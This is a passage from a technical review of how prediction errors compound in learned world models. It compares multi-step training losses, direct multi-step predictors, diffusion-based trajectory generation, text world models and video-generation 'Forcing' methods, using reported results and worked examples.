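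The extra term matters in the earlier example, where a system starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step. Data as Demonstrator added a false pair, which made the refitted slope overshoot to 0.884. The two-step loss compares $\theta$ with 0.9 and $\theta^2$ with 0.81, and a slope of 0.9 fits both exactly. This loss creates no false pair because changing the slope also changes the input to the second step.

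Backpropagating through all $h$ steps requires a differentiable model, which rules out the random forests that Data as Demonstrator can use. It also requires storing the intermediate results of every step until the backward pass is complete.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The gradient of the last prediction with respect to the first is a product of $h-1$ factors $\partial f/\partial s$, one for each step between them. This gradient vanishes if the factors are mostly below 1 in size and explodes if they are mostly above 1.

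For the model $\hat s_{t+1}=\theta\hat s_t$, the prediction $j$ steps ahead is $\theta^js_t$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $j\theta^{j-1}s_t$. With $s_t=1$, the derivative at 50 steps is about $10^{-13}$ for $\theta=0.5$, 0.29 for $\theta=0.9$, and 5,300 for $\theta=1.1$. The gradient of the squared loss is proportional to this derivative times the prediction error, which also grows in an expanding system.

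These same factors stretch or shrink errors during a rollout, so the multi-step loss is hardest to use on systems whose rollouts drift most. In an expanding system, the last few steps dominate the gradient, and one large update can ruin a model that was nearly right. Modellers usually respond by capping the size of the gradient or shortening the training rollout. A vanishing gradient does less harm, since the early errors it fails to correct would have faded anyway.

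The multi-step loss can also have false solutions. A slope of −0.9 predicts the second step of the shrinking system perfectly, since $(-0.9)^2=0.81$, but gets the first step badly wrong. Benechehab and colleagues plot such a loss for a true slope of 0.78, and a false solution with a negative slope appears once the second step has more than about three quarters of the weight. A gradient method that starts on the wrong side of the peak between the two solutions can get stuck at the false one.

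### How much should each step count?

A loss that weights every step equally mostly penalizes errors at the end of the rollout, where they are larger. If errors merely add up, the squared error at step 10 is a hundred times that at step 1. Benechehab and colleagues note that two earlier teams that used equal weights saw improvements only with short losses of 2 to 5 steps, and this imbalance may be why. A third team used ten steps successfully for model predictive control.

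Benechehab and colleagues make the weights $\alpha_j$ proportional to $\beta^j$ and choose $\beta$ by trial. A value of 0.1 puts about 90% of the weight on the first step, while values above 1 favour later steps. With a ten-step loss, the best $\beta$ was about 0.5 on average, which puts half the weight on the first step, a quarter on the second, and almost none on the last few. The average step, weighted by $\alpha_j$, was between 2.1 and 2.7. They conclude that the later terms act mainly as a regulariser, mildly constraining a model that still learns mostly from single steps.

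They also tried to learn the weights from the data. If the model predicts a Gaussian distribution at each step, the likelihood divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so steps with uncertain predictions count less. When trained on two steps, the model gave more weight to the first if the data were noiseless and balanced the two if there was some noise. But its long rollouts were inaccurate, probably because it underestimated its variance, and they went back to fixed weights.

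### Why noise might favour longer losses

Benechehab and colleagues argue that the multi-step loss is most useful when the sensors are noisy. Suppose a system starts at exactly 1 and shrinks by a factor $\theta$ at each step, and the sensor adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The measurement after one step is an unbiased estimate of $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The square root of the measurement after two steps also estimates $\theta$, and when the noise is small its standard deviation is roughly $\sigma/(2\theta)$, or $0.56\sigma$ for $\theta=0.9$. The second estimate is more precise because a small change in $\theta$ moves the second state almost twice as far as the first, while the noise stays the same.

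The square root also introduces a bias, which becomes large when the noise is strong. In simulations, a loss with equal weights on the two steps gave an estimate that varied less than the estimate from either step alone and had no significant bias.

The two-step loss uses more measurements than the one-step loss, but it still had the lowest variance when the one-step method was also trained to predict the second measurement from the first. This extra training lowered the one-step method's variance but made it biased, because the noisy first measurement was now an input, and noise in the inputs flattens a fitted slope.

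### Results on simulated robots

Benechehab and colleagues tested the loss on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, propelling a jointed snake through water (Swimmer), and running with a two-legged cheetah (HalfCheetah). Of the eight data sets, some came from a random policy, some from a policy halfway through training, and some from everything a policy did while it learned. They added Gaussian noise of up to 5% of each variable's range to the measurements and trained the same network with losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 steps.

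They scored rollouts by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average state. The table gives the mean $R^2$ over forecasts of 1 to 100 steps. In each cell, the first number is for training with the one-step loss and the second is for training with the ten-step loss.

| Data set | No noise | 1% noise | 2% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, random | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.86 → 0.95 | 0.51 → 0.84 |
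| Cart and pole, mixed | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.43 → 0.46 |
| Cart and pole, full | 0.71 → 0.88 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Swimmer, random | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.87 → 0.89 |
| Swimmer, mixed | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.85 → 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 0.52 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 0.54 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.69 → 0.75 |

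The multi-step loss improved 20 of the 24 results. It should rarely do much worse than the one-step loss, since the two are nearly the same when $\beta$ is small.

The link between noise and the benefit of multi-step training is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Benechehab and colleagues report that, over forecasts of up to 50 steps, the benefit rose with noise on most data sets. In the 100-step results above, it rose steadily on only two of the eight, and on four it was largest with no noise. On several of those four, the one-step model did much better with a little noise than with none. Noise in the training inputs may already make a network's rollouts steadier, which would leave less for the multi-step loss to correct.

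Better predictions didn't reliably produce better control. On the mixed cart-and-pole data, the team trained a policy inside each model and used it to guide model predictive control. Without noise, the one-step model earned a return of nearly 700. Models trained with two- and four-step losses did marginally better, but the one trained with a ten-step loss did worse. With 1% noise, all the returns fell sharply, and the multi-step models did no better than the one-step model, even though the ten-step loss raised the mean $R^2$ from 0.54 to 0.68 on the same data. Choosing $\beta$ by the return gave a marginal improvement, but measuring the return requires the real system, which someone working only from recordings can't use.

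### Jumping to a later state

A direct multi-step model takes the present state and a sequence of actions, and predicts the state that follows the last action. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained $H$ separate functions, one for each number of steps:

$$\hat s_{t+h}=\hat T_h(s_t,a_t,a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+h-1}),\qquad h=1,\dots,H.$$

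The input state is always real, so none of the functions ever has to interpret a distorted prediction.

A policy that reacts to the state needs intermediate states too. To simulate such a policy, Asadi and colleagues choose the first action from the real starting state and predict the second state with $\hat T_1$. They use that prediction to choose the second action, then give $\hat T_2$ the real starting state and both actions to predict the third state. Later steps follow the same pattern. The models never take a predicted state as input, which removes one way for errors to compound. Errors can still compound through the actions, because a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong action.

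They also compare bounds on the error in the total reward over $H$ steps. Suppose the reward has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The bound for a one-step model multiplies the error made at step $h$ by $H-h$, since that error affects all the later rewards. The bound for the direct model is the sum of the errors of the functions $\hat T_1$ to $\hat T_{H-1}$. With $H=50$ and an error of 0.01 everywhere, the bounds are 12.25 and 0.49.

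This comparison favours the direct model by assuming that it predicts 49 steps ahead as accurately as one. If its error grew in proportion to the number of steps, from 0.01 to 0.49, the two bounds would be equal. Asadi and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of functions can fit noise, to argue that the error grows slowly. For their type of network, this measure grows with the length of the action sequence. But they assume that the training error is the same for every number of steps. That is doubtful for a chaotic system, whose state after 50 steps is a far more complicated function of its starting state than its state after one.

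In their experiments, the direct model, predicting up to 8 steps ahead, matched or beat the one-step model on a cart and pole, a two-link swinging arm and a simulated moon landing, averaged over 100 runs. For the moon landing, they also used each model to choose actions, guided by a separately learned estimate of each action's value. The benefit was largest partway through training. Early on, both the model and the value estimates were poor, and later the value estimates were good enough to choose actions without a model. All three tasks have few state variables and a small set of possible actions.

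### What direct prediction costs

Training $H$ functions takes $H$ times as much computation as training one. Simulating with them takes no longer, and Asadi and colleagues found that the total running time was always less than double.

When each step has its own function, the number of parameters grows faster than the number of steps. A linear one-step model of the cart and pole, with four state variables and one action, has 20 coefficients. Twenty separate linear functions that each receive the state and all twenty actions have 1,920 coefficients in total.

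The greatest drawback of a direct model may be that it is less flexible about actions. If the cart has two possible pushes, there are 256 sequences of eight pushes, and a recording shows only one of them from each state it visits. A one-step model can still simulate an unrecorded sequence, provided that its training data covers each push in similar states. A direct model has to generalise to the new sequence as a whole, which is a problem for planning because planners constantly generate new sequences.

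In 2021, Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this problem. Instead of a list of actions, their trajectory-based model takes the few numbers that define a controller, such as how strongly it reacts to the lean of a pole, along with the starting state and how far ahead to predict. The input stays the same size at every horizon, and one network covers them all. A 200-step recording of a single controller contains 19,900 pairs of an earlier and a later state, though the pairs overlap so much that they provide far less information than 19,900 independent examples would. However, a planner can only use the model to search among controllers of that type, not to predict the result of an arbitrary sequence of actions.

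### Generating all the steps together

A diffusion model can also generate a whole stretch of trajectory at once. At each denoising stage, it revises all the states, actions and rewards together, so an early state can still change to agree with a later one. Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) say in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this drastically reduces compounding error.

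These models need a lot of computation, so in practice they usually generate stretches much shorter than the task. They also learn to imitate the trajectories in their training data, including the choice of actions, so the user has to steer them towards other behaviour. Foffano and colleagues describe two earlier methods for this. PolyGRAD steers the samples towards the actions of the current policy. Diffuser steers them towards high reward by shifting the trajectory slightly at each stage in the direction that increases total reward.

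Steering by reward is short-sighted when the stretch is short. In an example from the paper, the model generates three steps. One of two paths earns slightly more within those steps, so the steering favours it, even though the other leads to a reward of 10 just after the stretch ends. Foffano and colleagues instead steer by the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action, counting all later rewards. On four simulated robot tasks, they report higher returns than with either earlier method, in some cases about twice as high. These results support steering by advantage, but the comparison with other diffusion models can't measure how much joint generation reduces drift.

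Steering can also distort the simulation. Diffuser's rule multiplies the probability of a trajectory by $e$ raised to its total reward. Suppose a fair coin gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The steered model should then produce heads 73% of the time, although no action can influence the coin. A planner that used these samples as forecasts would overestimate the chance of heads.

### Three predictors for the same linear system

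None of these experiments shows clearly when each approach should win. Somalwar and colleagues answer this for linear systems, where they can calculate the errors exactly. The system is stable, random disturbances affect it at every step, and the training data come from one long run with random actions. They compare three ways to predict the next $H$ measurements from the current one and the planned actions:

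- fit a one-step model in the ordinary way and roll it out
- fit a one-step model with an equally weighted multi-step loss
- fit a separate linear regression for each step ahead

If the measurements include the full state, all three methods approach the best possible forecast as the data grow. Each method's excess error is roughly a constant divided by the number of measurements. The constant is smallest for the ordinary one-step model, larger for the multi-step loss, and largest for direct prediction, though some of these constants can be equal.

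The one-step model performs best because it correctly assumes that the same rule applies at every step, and its training targets are the least noisy, each containing only one step's disturbance. Training with the multi-step loss uses the same assumption, but the later targets contain the disturbances of several steps. The direct model estimates a separate rule for each horizon, without using the fact that the two-step rule is the one-step rule applied twice.

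The gap between the direct and one-step models depends on how quickly the influence of past states fades. For a system with one state variable, no actions and forecasts of up to five steps, the formulas give the direct model 3.2 times the excess error of the one-step model when the true slope is 0.5, but only 1.2 times when it is 0.9. With a slope of 0.5, the state five steps ahead hardly depends on the present one. A rollout reproduces this weak dependence because $0.5^5$ is only about 0.03 and a small error in the slope barely changes it, while the direct model has to estimate the near-zero coefficient from noisy data in a separate regression. At 0.9, an error in the slope compounds through the rollout, which removes most of the one-step model's advantage.

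This convergence doesn't occur in larger systems if part of the state still fades quickly. In simulations with two state variables and 2,500 data sets, the gap persisted as one part of the system became slower.

#### Why partial observation reverses the order

The ranking changes if the sensor is noisy or misses part of the state. All three methods then have some error that no amount of data can remove. This error is lowest for direct prediction, higher for the multi-step loss, and highest for the ordinary one-step model, though ties are again possible.

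The proof is short. With unlimited data, the direct method finds the best linear forecast for every horizon. The multi-step loss finds the best forecast that a rollout of a single rule can produce. Such rollouts are a subset of the linear forecasts, so the best of them can't beat the direct method. The ordinary one-step model also rolls out a single rule, but that rule is trained only to predict the first step.

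The earlier system shows why. Its true slope is 0.9, but sensor noise lowers the fitted one-step slope to 0.8. The best two-step forecast is 0.72 times the reading, since the true state shrinks by another factor of 0.9. A rollout applies 0.8 twice and gives 0.64, which corrects for sensor noise a second time even though the predicted value contains no new noise. The direct model fits both 0.8 and 0.72. An equally weighted two-step loss gives a slope of about 0.84, so the forecasts are 0.84 and 0.70 times the reading. Both are slightly wrong, but together they are closer to the best values than the one-step model's 0.8 and 0.64.

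In an example from Somalwar and colleagues, the bias goes the other way. The true system is

$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+z_t+\text{noise},\qquad z_{t+1}=0.9\,z_t+\text{noise},$$

and the sensor reports only $x$, with noise added. The system's spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is 0.9, but that of the fitted one-step model is 0.99. A high reading of $x$ usually means that the hidden $z$ has been pushing it upward and still is, so the next reading will be almost as high. A model that sees only $x$ can express this only by shrinking it very slowly. The hidden push fades after a while, but the rollout keeps multiplying by 0.99.

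The table gives the share of the current reading that each forecast retains, calculated from these equations.

| Steps ahead | Best forecast from one reading | One-step rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

At 20 steps, the model's rollout has a larger squared error than always predicting zero, even though the model is the best possible one-step predictor.

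All three predictors use only the latest reading. A model that also received earlier readings could estimate the hidden push from how $x$ has been moving, which would remove much of the one-step approach's disadvantage. Adding earlier readings might therefore be a simpler way to get part of the benefit of direct prediction here.

With few data, a direct model may still do worse under partial observation, because its many coefficients are poorly estimated. Somalwar and colleagues found the same two rankings, one for full observation and one for partial observation, in a small nonlinear system with 300 measurements per data set, at horizons of 5 to 25 steps. In the fully observed case, though, they gave the models the one squared quantity that made a linear fit suitable.

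This theory explains only some of the results of Benechehab and colleagues. It explains why a multi-step loss can help when measurements are noisy, but not why it helped on noiseless data, where the simulators reported the full state. Those simulators were also deterministic, so the later targets didn't contain the accumulated disturbances that are the main reason a multi-step loss does worse in the linear case. A neural network fitted to limited data is never exactly right, and training on later steps may help to choose among networks that fit single steps almost equally well.

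#### From forecasts to control

Somalwar and colleagues then used each predictor for model predictive control with a 20-step plan. The goal was to keep the system near zero without large actions.

With the full state observed, the one-step model again did best. The team proves that its control cost approaches the optimum at least as fast as that of the multi-step loss, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with the length of the plan. In the simulation, direct prediction came second and the multi-step loss last, even though the multi-step loss gave better forecasts than direct prediction. A lower average forecast error didn't guarantee better control, even in this simple setting.

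Under partial observation, the more important question was whether the controller kept the system stable. In one simulated system with two eigenvalues of 0.75, only the direct predictor produced a stabilising controller. When one eigenvalue was lowered to 0.6, the problem seems to have been milder, affecting the one-step model only when data were scarce, but the paper's sentence on this case contradicts itself.

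Somalwar and colleagues offer two explanations. First, direct prediction has less bias, so the resulting controller is closer to one that works. Second, errors many steps ahead come mostly from the parts of the system that fade most slowly, and these parts determine whether a controller can stabilise it. Training on long forecasts therefore focuses on the parts that matter most for stability. Both explanations are informal, and the team leaves a general theory to future work.

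### A test on worlds made of text

The linear theory suggests that direct prediction should do well when the model can't see the full state and has enough data. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a test far from the linear setting. Its language models read the history of an interaction and a list of future actions, then predict what the environment will report. The reports reveal only part of the underlying state in all three environments: ScienceWorld, which simulates school science tasks; Jericho, a collection of text adventures; and CEO-Bench, which simulates a company.

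The recursive model predicts one step at a time, using each prediction as input to the next, while the direct model receives all the actions and predicts only the final report. Both start from the same language model and train on the same recordings. Each test kept the target report fixed and moved the starting point further back, so forecasts of different lengths had the same target.

The table gives the recursive model's score first and the direct model's second. The ScienceWorld score measures how many facts the forecast gets right, the CEO-Bench score measures how close forecast quantities such as cash and subscribers are to their actual values, and the Jericho score measures how much the forecast overlaps with the real text. Higher is better for all three.

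| Environment | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 94.5 / 97.0 | 84.7 / 91.2 | 73.7 / 79.6 |
| CEO-Bench | 92.5 / 89.0 | 84.3 / 82.7 | 70.3 / 74.8 |
| Jericho | 38.0 / 31.3 | 25.2 / 22.7 | 20.3 / 21.3 |

On CEO-Bench and Jericho, the recursive model was better up to five steps, but the direct model was better at ten. At 20 steps on Jericho, the direct model scored 20.2 and the recursive model 15.1. On ScienceWorld, the direct model was better at every number of steps tested.

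The long forecasts agree with the linear theory. The direct model's worse results at one step don't follow from it, because a separate regression for one step is the same as a one-step model. Wang and colleagues used a single network for all horizons, so learning the long forecasts may have made it less accurate on the short ones. Separate networks would avoid this conflict, but each would have fewer examples to learn from.

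#### Writing down the steps in between

Wang and colleagues' own method tries to combine the two approaches. The model first summarises the history as a list of facts. Then, in one pass, it writes the changes that each action will cause. Ordinary program code applies these changes to the list and leaves the other facts as they were. Training rewards accurate reports at intermediate points as well as at the end, much as a multi-step loss does.

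At ten steps, this method scored 89.4 on ScienceWorld and 81.7 on CEO-Bench, well above both models in the table. Part of the gain came from the fact list and the extra rewards. The method scored an average of 3.1 points higher on CEO-Bench than a recursive version with the same backbone, data and stage of training, and the same kind of fact list.

The method still involves some feedback. A language model generates one word at a time, so its predicted change for the fifth action depends on its predictions for the first four. But its input still includes the original list and all the actions, whereas each call of the recursive model receives only the latest predicted list. The benefit may therefore come from keeping the reliable starting information available, which would be consistent with the role of memory in the linear case.

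To study how errors spread, Wang and colleagues added a false fact to the starting list, saying that the company was losing $5,000 a week. This lowered the recursive model's score by 11.1 points on average and the full method's by 1.7, which they interpreted as reduced propagation of errors. The evidence for that is mixed. The recursive model's score had already dropped 8.0 points at one step, before any prediction had been fed back, compared with 3.0 for the full method, and after the third step the recursive model's drop fluctuated without growing. It is also unclear whether a smaller drop is better here, because a faithful simulator given the false fact should have predicted falling cash.

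Their last test matters more for planning. They continued the same company history under three strategies, such as aggressive growth and cost cutting, and checked whether each forecast was closer to the outcome of its own strategy than to the others. To allow for outcomes that were easy to tell apart anyway, they subtracted the score of a forecaster that wasn't given the strategy. The full method scored slightly above this baseline, by 0.024, while the recursive and direct models scored below it, by 0.040 and 0.036. Direct prediction made the ten-step forecasts more accurate but hardly improved the model's ability to distinguish one plan from another.

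## How do video and latent world models sustain long rollouts?

A video world model may feed back images of 400,000 pixels each, compared with the four numbers a cart-and-pole model feeds back at every step. But developers want video models to run for minutes, as playable games or as simulators for robots. Most of the training methods they have proposed since 2024 have "Forcing" in their names, after teacher forcing.

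### Generating a video chunk by chunk

The video models discussed here use diffusion to generate one short chunk at a time, typically about three quarters of a second. In training, the modeller mixes a real chunk $x$ with random noise at a level $\tau$, using the formula given earlier for resampled frames, and trains the network to predict the difference between the noise and $x$. If the prediction is right, subtracting $\tau$ times it from the mixture gives back $x$ exactly. To generate a new chunk, the model removes the noise in 4 to 50 steps, with the earlier chunks as context, and adds the finished chunk to the history.

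Each step of the rollout therefore generates one chunk, and a 50-second video takes only about 67 steps, but that is enough for compounding errors to ruin it. If every chunk were 1% more saturated than the last, the colours would be nearly twice as saturated by the end.

*Clean Forcing* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical failure. Within 20 seconds, a scene of someone pouring a drink becomes oversaturated and the glass disappears. Other rollouts lose texture and sharpness. *Rolling Forcing* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes slow changes in exposure and white balance when a model receives only the most recent frames.

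Training loss is a poor indicator of such failures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Next Forcing* that neighbouring chunks look so alike that a network can predict the next one fairly well by copying the last. At 50 frames per second, copying gives an almost perfect prediction. During a rollout, a model that relies on copying will presumably copy its own errors too.

### Adding noise to the past

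The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the past frames during training and keep the clean next frame as the target. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues did this in 2020 for learned simulators of water and sand, and Valevski and colleagues in 2024 for a neural network that runs a playable version of Doom. The model learns not to rely on every detail of the past frames. Input and target still come from the same recording, so they share the same chance events. This suggests that mild noise should avoid the problem in Talvitie's coin example.

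Diffusion Forcing, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, draws a separate noise level for each frame during training and gives the network these levels as input. The network learns to continue from past frames that are clean, partly noisy or completely hidden by noise. During a rollout, the user can add a little noise to the generated frames and label them as slightly noisy, so that the network relies on them less. SkyReels-V2, an open video model, uses this method.

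Noise hides useful details along with the errors. Liu and colleagues argue that a model's scenes are less consistent over time when it has no clean reference.

Random noise also differs from model errors in that it varies independently from place to place, while an error such as a colour shift changes the whole picture in one direction. Wan2.1, the open video model that most of these methods build on, compresses each image into a grid of 6,240 positions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 changes the average over that grid by only about 0.0025. A network could still recover the average colour of the noisy history almost exactly, and carry it forward even if it was wrong.

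Three experiments suggest that this difference matters. Guo and colleagues compared noise with Resampling Forcing, their method in which the model partly regenerates each past frame and so adds its own errors. Visual quality on VBench, a set of automatic scores for generated video, was 61.9 with noise and 64.3 with resampling. It was 62.5 when they resampled each frame separately, so that errors couldn't pass from one frame to the next.

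In the second experiment, from *Trajectory Forcing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added noise to the history of a model trained on its own output. The overall score for 5-second videos fell slightly, from 84.2 to 84.0 or less. Wang, Shin and colleagues added noise during 50-second rollouts and measured a quality loss of 12.1 points, versus 11.3 without noise. They count this as an increase, but the difference is only about one standard error.

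Xu and colleagues report that noisy histories raised the success rate on simulated robot manipulation tasks from 69.8% to 75.6%. But in this setting, real camera images replace the generated frames after each action, so the model seldom has to continue from its own output. The noise may have helped by making it harder for the model to copy the last chunk, rather than by reducing drift.

### Why a generated history has no correct next frame

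Training on the model's own frames would match the conditions of a rollout more closely, but the recorded frames would no longer be the right targets. Suppose a recorded dog turns left on a beach, while the model, starting from the same first second, makes it turn right. The next recorded frame shows the dog somewhere else, so a model trained to predict it would learn to make dogs jump across the beach. Liu and colleagues explain that the usual denoising loss can't correct exposure bias because it would need the true continuation of each generated history, and no such data exist.

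Wang, Shin and colleagues found that drift increased when they tried a correction tied to real recordings, which could pair a generated history with a frame from a different scene. Presumably, this mismatch is another form of Talvitie's coin problem, and training on it would teach the model to rely less on its history.

### Self Forcing compares distributions

Self Forcing, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no correct next frame because it judges whole videos. It relies on a teacher, a large video model that denoises all the frames of a 5-second clip together and therefore has no rollout. The student is the model that will later run chunk by chunk. One round of training works as follows:

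1. The student generates a video from a text prompt, using its own earlier chunks as history.
2. The training program adds noise to the finished video.
3. The teacher estimates how to change the noisy video to make it more probable as a real video. A second network, which trains continually on the student's output, estimates how to change it to make it more probable as one of the student's videos.
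4. The student's parameters move so that its videos change in the first direction minus the second.

The direction in which a sample becomes more probable fastest is called the score. If $G$ is the student, $\theta$ its parameters and $x_\tau$ the noisy video, the gradient of the loss is approximately

$$-\,\mathbf E\left[\big(s_{\text{data}}(x_\tau)-s_{\text{gen}}(x_\tau)\big)\,\frac{dG}{d\theta}\right],$$

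where $s_{\text{data}}$ and $s_{\text{gen}}$ are the two estimated scores.

An example with single numbers instead of videos shows how this works without pairs. If the real data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the student's output follows one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, then at any point $x$ the data score is $-x$ and the student's score is $-(x-2)$. The data score minus the student's score is −2 everywhere, so every sample moves down towards the data, although no sample has a particular data point as its target. Once the two curves coincide, the correction is zero.

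The same reasoning suggests that Self Forcing avoids the coin problem. A video in which the coin lands tails and stays tails is as plausible as one in which it lands heads and stays heads, regardless of how it landed in any particular recording. A video in which the coin turns over by itself is implausible, so training corrects it.

A model trained with Self Forcing may still produce outcomes with the wrong probabilities. The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises impossible videos much more heavily than missing ones. For a fair coin toss, a student that always produced heads would receive a penalty of only $\ln 2\approx0.69$, while one that sometimes produced something impossible would receive an infinite penalty, or a very large one after the added noise. The student also learns to match the teacher's distribution of videos, including its errors.

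To save memory, Self Forcing treats earlier chunks as fixed when it uses them to generate later ones. Training therefore can't use an error in the sixth chunk to adjust how the model generates the second. Data as Demonstrator leaves out a similar effect of earlier predictions on later errors.

*Connected Self Forcing* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) restores part of this connection. It generates the video as before, then recomputes each later chunk while treating the stored features of earlier chunks as adjustable. This shows how those features should change, and the correction passes to the computations that produced the earlier chunk, but not back through the generation of the chunks before it. Recomputing takes extra time but avoids storing the whole rollout.

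In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on a one-dimensional series, Self Forcing's long-range error stopped falling during training, while the connected version kept approaching the result of full backpropagation. They also report better image quality and steadier subjects and backgrounds in videos of 60 and 240 seconds.

### Past the trained window

Self Forcing makes training conditions match those at generation time only up to the length of the training rollouts. Liu and colleagues found that errors still accumulate severely once a video runs past that length. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern over 15 seconds. With a teacher for 5-second clips, Self Forcing's visual quality score fell from 67.1 in the first five seconds to 66.2 in the next five and 63.0 in the last five. Past the training length, the history contains errors from more steps than any training history did, and training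 never applied a loss to output that late in a video.

Rolling Forcing trains on 5-second windows too, but generates videos lasting several minutes. It works on five chunks at once, from one that is almost clean to one that is pure noise. Each pass finishes the first chunk, makes the other four a little cleaner and adds a new chunk of noise at the end. Because the chunks can influence one another until they are finished, a later chunk can help correct an earlier one. The model also keeps the first frames of the video in its context throughout, to keep colours and objects consistent. It encodes their position as if they came just before the recent frames, because the network has never trained on frames minutes apart.

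Liu and colleagues measured drift as the difference in image quality between the first and last five seconds of a 30-second video. Drift was 0.01 with the full method, 4.63 without the anchor, and 0.89 for a version that both trained and ran one chunk at a time. The anchor may therefore matter more than the joint denoising, which Liu and colleagues describe as crucial. Part of their evidence is that drift was 5.53 when a model trained with joint denoising ran without it, but that test creates a new mismatch between training and use.

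When Guo and colleagues let their model select which past frames to use, it mostly selected the first and latest ones, which is independent support for the anchor.

An anchor suits a video of one scene. In a world that a user can walk through, the opening frames may soon show a place the user has left, and it isn't clear that their colours should still determine those of new frames. Joint denoising also makes interaction harder, because by the time the model finishes a chunk, it has already begun work on the next three seconds, before the user has chosen any action for them. Guo and colleagues similarly object that such methods give up frame-by-frame interaction.

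*Trajectory Forcing* questions whether the mismatch is the only cause of drift. Citing two other papers from 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues state that colour shifts and blur remain even when models train on their own histories. The recursion for error growth gives a reason to expect this, because training on the right kind of input makes each new error smaller but doesn't remove it or stop later steps from magnifying it. The paper's own 30-second tests can't show whether drift has another cause, because they use models trained on 5-second videos, so the mismatch returns after the first five seconds.

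They blame part of the drift on what the history contains. A model normally sees only the finished version of the previous chunk, even while it is still working out the rough layout of the current one. Trajectory Forcing instead shows it an intermediate version that is somewhat cleaner than the current chunk. If $p$ measures progress from pure noise (0) to a finished chunk (1), the model sees the earlier chunk at about

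$$\frac{\gamma p}{1+(\gamma-1)p}.$$

With $\gamma=2$, a half-finished chunk uses a two-thirds-finished version of the previous chunk. This reduced drift over 30 seconds to 1.4, compared with 2.2 for Self Forcing. On 5-second videos, it raised the overall score to 85.2, compared with 84.2 when using only finished chunks.

### Paired targets after all

Resampling Forcing needs no teacher model, because its regenerated history stays close enough to the recording for the real next frame to remain a reasonable target. In the 15-second tests, its visual quality started below Self Forcing's but fell only from 64.7 in the first five seconds to 64.0 in the last five. Guo and colleagues trained the model on longer videos, 15-second clips, which may explain part of this advantage. LongLive, which is trained on long rollouts with a teacher model evaluating 5-second pieces of them, stayed at about 67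 throughout.

Clean Forcing uses the model's own predictions as training targets. Wang, Shin and colleagues take a chunk from a drifted rollout, add noise to it and ask the same network to denoise it twice, once with the drifted history and once with a clean history. The difference between the two predictions is the error caused by the drifted history. They train a small add-on, with 0.4% as many parameters as the model, to make the prediction from the drifted history match the one from the clean history. The clean histories can be real clips or 5-second clips that the model generates in one piece, without a rollout.

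About 95% of the difference between the two predictions stayed the same when the researchers drew new random noise. They conclude that drift is largely systematic and that a network can learn to correct it. But the measurement shows only that the error hardly depends on the noise when both histories are given, and during a real rollout the add-on has no clean history. Tests on 128 new prompts provide better evidence. The loss of quality over 50 seconds fell from 11.3 points to 1.7, or to −0.2 when training also included 40 real clips.

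The add-on changes the rollouts, so it soon receives histories that were missing from its training data. As in DAgger, the team generates new rollouts with the add-on active and adds them to the data. They also train the add-on to reduce the error that each corrected chunk causes in the next one. Together, these steps lowered the quality loss from 4.8 to 1.7 points.

In the same experiments, comparing distributions without clean histories removed no drift. That result applies to a small add-on for a frozen model, whereas a fully trained Self Forcing model lost only 1.1 points on the same 128 prompts.

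### Drift scores can reward a still picture

Several of these models appear in more than one comparison, and the table shows how much their drift scores depend on the test. Liu and colleagues (first column) and Wang, Chen and colleagues (second column) compared the first and last five seconds of each video. Wang, Shin and colleagues (third column) subtracted the average quality of the whole video from that of its first fifth. CausVid is an earlier model that also learned from a teacher by comparing distributions.

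| Model | 200 prompts, 30 s | 128 prompts, 30 s | 128 prompts, 50 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyReels-V2 | 5.59 | – | 1.00 |
| CausVid | 2.18 | 2.72 | – |
| Self Forcing | 1.66 | 2.21 | 1.08 |
| LongLive | – | 0.60 | – |
| Rolling Forcing | 0.01 | 0.56 | – |
| Trajectory Forcing | – | 1.38 | – |
| Clean Forcing, no real video | – | – | 1.65 |
| Clean Forcing, 40 real clips | – | – | −0.16 |

SkyReels-V2 drifted more than three times as much as Self Forcing in the first test and about the same amount in the third. In a study, 33 viewers preferred the last 10 seconds of Clean Forcing's videos to Self Forcing's in 84% of judgments, but showed no clear preference between Clean Forcing and SkyReels-V2.

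Low drift can mean that a video barely moves, since a photograph repeated for 30 seconds would have a drift of zero. Rolling Forcing and LongLive have the lowest drift in the second column, but Wang, Chen and colleagues also measured the lowest temporal quality for them, 82.0 and 81.3 compared with 90.4 for Trajectory Forcing. They interpret the low scores as a sign of nearly static videos. A video with little movement can also score well for smoothness. When Wang, Shin and colleagues tested a method that steers each new chunk by its history, the smoothness score rose from 91.1 to 94.5 while the movement score fell from 29.7 to 0.8.

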